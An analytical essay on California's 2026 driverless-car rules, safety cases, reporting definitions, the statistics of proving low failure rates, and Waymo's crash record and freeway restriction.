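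A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. California lists 14 subjects that a safety case must address, including remote assistance, incident response and cybersecurity. Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV wide discretion.

The rules are weakest on irregular events. Under them, a company's account of its testing "may include" how the tests cover known and unknown unsafe scenarios, so the company could apparently leave this out. Companies are also not specifically asked how often a shield intervenes, or whether it relies on the same sensors as the learned policy.

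### What changed in 2026

Under the previous rules, a manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The 2026 rules still require this certification, but the DMV now also examines the safety case and may bring in outside experts to help. Some companies objected that this goes further than the industry's own standard for safety cases, but the DMV rejected the objection.

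New rules require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes when officials want it cleared. These rules would have mattered in San Francisco's power cut, when Waymo kept city dispatchers on hold. Companies can direct the cars only while the cars still have a network connection.

Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that the important part is what happens afterwards. The notices still give a public authority its own record of violations, though only of those an officer sees.

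The DMV can now also limit how many cars a company runs, and on which roads, at what hours and in what weather they drive, without suspending its permit. It can also require the company to put a person back in the car.

### What the reports leave out

Companies in the testing stages report monthly, and those with deployment permits report quarterly. How many of the problems appear in these reports depends on how the reporting terms are defined.

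A car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. Under this definition, Waymo would have had to report only about 60 of its 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut, because the cars drove on by themselves after the others. The reports must state whether an immobilised car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of a company's cars were stuck within 50 m of each other.

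Hard-braking reports are the closest thing to a public record of what a shield does. A company has to report each time a test car slows by at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more. It also has to report what the software identified as the reason for braking, and one permitted answer is "no recognized object", which should expose some false alarms. But the requirement covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so a company does not have to report a hard stop beside a school on a 25 mph street. Once a company has a deployment permit, the rules do not require regular braking reports for its commercial fleet.

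Companies also have to report when a safety driver takes over because of a system failure. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, including when its performance is degraded. It is unclear whether this definition covers a system that is working as designed but is about to drive the car between two traffic cones.

### How many encounters are enough

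Suppose a shield fails in a share p of its encounters with some event, such as a closed lane. If the encounters are independent, which repeated passes of the same row of cones are not, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run this long without a failure would have a chance of less than about 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

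| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters without a failure | Miles if the event occurs every 10,000 miles | Miles if it occurs every million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 1% | 300 | 3 million | 300 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 million | 3 billion |

If an event occurs once per million miles on average, there is a 95% chance that a car will not encounter it in California's 50,000 test miles. A company could therefore complete this stage of testing without learning anything about the event.

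The minimum mileage also provides little evidence about ordinary crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Americans have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver has a 90% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one, and a driver who crashes ten times as often still has a 35% chance. The mileage is useful mainly because it gives the company and the DMV some driving data to examine alongside the safety case.

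A million miles without a reported injury can leave the injury rate very uncertain. *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, covers Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel. It lists no reported injuries, two collisions serious enough to compare with a national crash database, and 18 minor contacts. By the rule above, the true rate could still have been as high as three injury crashes per million miles, which is more than the average American's rate of police-reported crashes of all severities.

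A lower rate of fatal crashes is even harder to demonstrate. The United States has about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven, so a company's cars would need to drive between 214 and 273 million miles without one to show that their rate is lower.

Each failure during the trial raises the number of encounters a company needs. To show a failure rate below 1%, it needs 300 encounters with no failures, about 474 with one, and about 630 with two. If it repairs the software after a failure, it cannot discard the failure and keep the earlier clean encounters, because those came from the software that failed.

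### When the safety driver acts first

A safety driver protects the public during a trial, but also removes much of the evidence about the shield. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s towards a stopped lorry that the policy has missed. The shield would brake 20 m before the lorry, but a careful safety driver brakes at 35 m, more than a second earlier. The car stops safely, but the trial doesn't show whether the shield would have worked.

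If the safety driver takes over before the shield acts in 95 of 100 dangerous encounters, the shield has to act in only five. Succeeding in all five shows, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below 45%, whereas succeeding in all 100 would have shown that the rate is below 3%. The five are also unlikely to be typical, because they are the cases in which the danger looked mild enough for the driver to wait or the driver was not paying attention.

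Waymo simulates what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes such simulations as one way of measuring how the system performs overall. The method is useful when the outcome depends mainly on the car, as with a stopped lorry. It is less reliable when the outcome depends on other people, because the simulation relies on assumptions about whether a pedestrian would have jumped back or a driver behind would have stopped.

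If a driver takes over because of a system failure, California requires the company to report it, even if such a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise use an optimistic simulator to leave its worst cases out of the record.

When a safety driver brakes before the shield intervenes, a company can still recover some evidence by recording the shield's calculations continuously. The record would show whether the shield had detected the hazard before the driver braked, and at what distance it would have intervened. It would not show whether the brakes would have slowed the vehicle as much as the shield's calculations assumed. Telling safety drivers to wait longer would produce that evidence but endanger other road users, so this should be tested on a closed course.

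### What a new release does to old evidence

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would encounter a once-per-million-miles event about four times a week, so collecting 300 encounters would take 75 weeks. If the company changes the relevant software during that time, part of the evidence will come from a version that is no longer on the road.

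How much of the old evidence still counts depends on what has changed. One way to express this is to give each old encounter a weight w between 0 and 1:

effective encounters = new encounters + w × old encounters

Suppose a fleet stopped correctly for 3,000 school buses with the old release and for 100 with the new one.

| Weight of an old encounter | Effective encounters | Upper bound on the failure rate |
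|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing relevant changed) | 3,100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 0 (the old evidence no longer applies) | 100 | 3% |

Nobody knows w in advance, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed when it changed how the cars behaved around school buses. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers a related problem that insurers have when a fleet moves to unfamiliar roads.

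A developer can estimate w by running the new release on recordings of the old encounters. If it makes the same decision in all 3,000, much of the old evidence probably still applies. If it makes a different decision in 200, someone has to examine those. Replay works best until the two releases diverge, because after that the recorded road users are reacting to what the old release did.

California's deployment rules require new approval for seven kinds of change: a different level of automation, type of road, area, vehicle model or schedule; a top speed more than 15 mph higher; and the removal of a restriction. Each requires an updated safety case and, for cars of ordinary size, at least 25,000 test miles. A new software release is not on the list, so a company can replace its whole prediction system without new approval, although it needs approval to drive for an extra hour each night.

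A good argument against adding every release to the list is that waiting for approval would also delay repairs. Waymo installed its first school-bus fix across the fleet in less than two weeks, while the DMV has 30 business days just to decide whether a deployment application is complete. It would be more practical to require companies to notify the DMV of each release that affects driving, install it on a small share of the fleet first, and report how those vehicles perform.

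### Who decides that a car is ready

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Waymo decides whether a deployment is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or installs a safety-relevant software update. The criteria are meant to show that the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended place, deals with known risks and has monitoring that can catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board then judge whether the remaining risk is within targets set beforehand. After deployment, Waymo compares its predictions with what happens on the road.

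Waymo's researchers have argued for some time that crash records have to be combined with other kinds of evidence (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, 2023), and the criteria reflect that view. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides hazards into those of the system's architecture, its behaviour and its operation in service. An overloaded remote team would presumably fall into the last group, which a test of the car alone would miss.

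This is more than California demands, but the company that wants to deploy the car also sets the targets and decides whether it has met them. The process also failed to stop the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus violations, either because the release passed the review or because Waymo wrongly judged that it was not relevant to safety.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 the company started to offer some rides without one. California would not have counted that employee as a safety driver, because its rules require a safety driver to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take control immediately.

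Wherever the monitor sits, the case for removing them depends on what would have happened without them. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car would have fewer police-reported crashes than the national average of 2.1 per million miles, a company needs about 1.4 million miles with no such crash and no intervention that prevented one. If the monitor prevented any crashes, the company needs more miles. Total miles driven with monitors are not enough to show this unless the company also publishes what the monitors did.

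Countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations instead require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else but remains available to take over. Approval requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and tests on tracks and public roads. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. UN regulators have since drafted a broader regulation that also covers cars without a driver and adds requirements for a safety case and monitoring in service.

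### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published much more evidence about crashes than California requires. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, dividing crashes into eleven types. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer such collisions with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes.

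Waymo's cars also led to 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers did, over 25.3 million miles. Claims are a useful measure because they do not depend on whether a driver called the police. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent models with driver-assistance features, so the difference is not just due to Waymo's cars being newer than average.

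These effects are large, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The design of the comparisons is more open to doubt. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers must estimate the number, and the result for less serious crashes depends on that estimate. They must also match the human figures to the kinds of road that Waymo uses. Waymo's staff took part in the research, but outsiders can check much of it because the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA.

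The 56.7 million miles are also too few to support conclusions about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash in that distance. The miles come from an earlier version of the service, too. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them after the comparison. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

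*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, so it does not need to estimate mileage. If a type makes up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, the driverless cars have reduced that type by more than the other types. This method works for every company that reports crashes, even if it does not publish its mileage, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less than human drivers overall.

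### A low average and a repeated fault

Waymo can have a low crash rate and still need recalls. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the national rate. It meets one closed lane every 100,000 miles and wrongly enters one in 100 of them, and one in 100 of these entries ends in a crash. The fleet would then wrongly enter a closed lane once every 10 million miles, but only about one in 500 of its crashes would result from this error.

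The fleet meets ten closed lanes per million miles. It enters one every ten million miles, and one in a hundred entries causes a crash. The fault therefore raises the total crash rate from 0.5 to 0.501 per million miles, far too little for any study to detect. Yet a fleet that drives four million miles a week enters a closed lane every two and a half weeks on average. Even if every entry caused a crash, the total rate would be 0.6 per million miles, and the company could still truthfully advertise that its cars crash far less often than human drivers.

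The average spreads the risk from the fault over millions of miles of ordinary streets, but the danger is concentrated on a few people in a few places, such as road workers inside a closure and children getting off a school bus.

Many of these failures also never enter the crash statistics, because no collision follows. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo judges its software on its ability to avoid crashes, complete trips and obey the rules of the road. The comparisons with human drivers measure crash avoidance. The school-bus violations and work-zone entries were failures to obey the rules of the road, and the long stops during the San Francisco power cut were failures to complete trips. Comparable figures for human drivers often don't exist, since nobody counts how often they enter a closed lane.

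A company should therefore publish, alongside its crash rate, the number of encounters and failures for each situation in which a single mistake could be serious. School buses, lane closures, emergency scenes and railway crossings would be a reasonable start.

### When to go back a stage

California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving shows how a company can return to an earlier stage on one type of road. The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which is the first stage. Its driverless service continues on city streets.

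The DMV acted after repeated incidents. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state. The DMV's legal test is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep driving before an investigation is complete. This test lets the DMV act quickly, but Waymo and the public must guess how many failures are too many.

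It would be better to agree in advance on the threshold for sending the fleet back. Suppose a safety case states that the cars enter at most one closed lane in 10,000, and the fleet meets 1,000 closures a week. The fleet should average at most one failure every ten weeks. At that rate, the chance of two or more failures in the same week is about 0.5%, so a rule that sent the fleet back after two in a week would do so by chance about once in four years. If the true rate were one in 500, the fleet would reach that threshold in most weeks. Several cars that enter the same closure should count as one failure, since they run the same software.

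Other signs call for different responses:

| What happens | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The same kind of failure recurs at a new place after a repair | Put safety drivers back in that situation |
| Road users behave in ways the shield's model rules out | Lower speeds or avoid those places until the model allows for it |
| A new release changes perception, prediction or the shield | Start with a few cars and replay old encounters |
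| Remote workers take longer than a set limit to answer | Reduce the number of cars on the road |
| The company cannot say how often its cars met the situation | Do not expand until it can |

Suspending driverless cars more broadly than a fault requires can also put passengers at risk. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a passenger who takes a human-driven car instead is about five times as likely to be in one. California's rules allow the DMV to suspend cars immediately while they have an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's November recalls cover its entire driverless fleet, so the DMV could take every Waymo robotaxi off the state's streets because of a fault on freeways. A restriction limited to freeways is easier to defend, and the safety argument against it is weaker because most of the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer comes from other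 roads.

The decision to let a company move forward again also needs a numerical threshold. Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, but the rules require only that a company submit data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV could instead set a failure rate that Waymo must rule out, and count only closures that its cars encountered while running the repaired software.

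A safety driver would hide less of the evidence at a lane closure than in an emergency. A car that is going to enter a closed lane usually plans that path some seconds before it gets there, so the company can count each such plan as a failure even if the driver takes over before the first cone.
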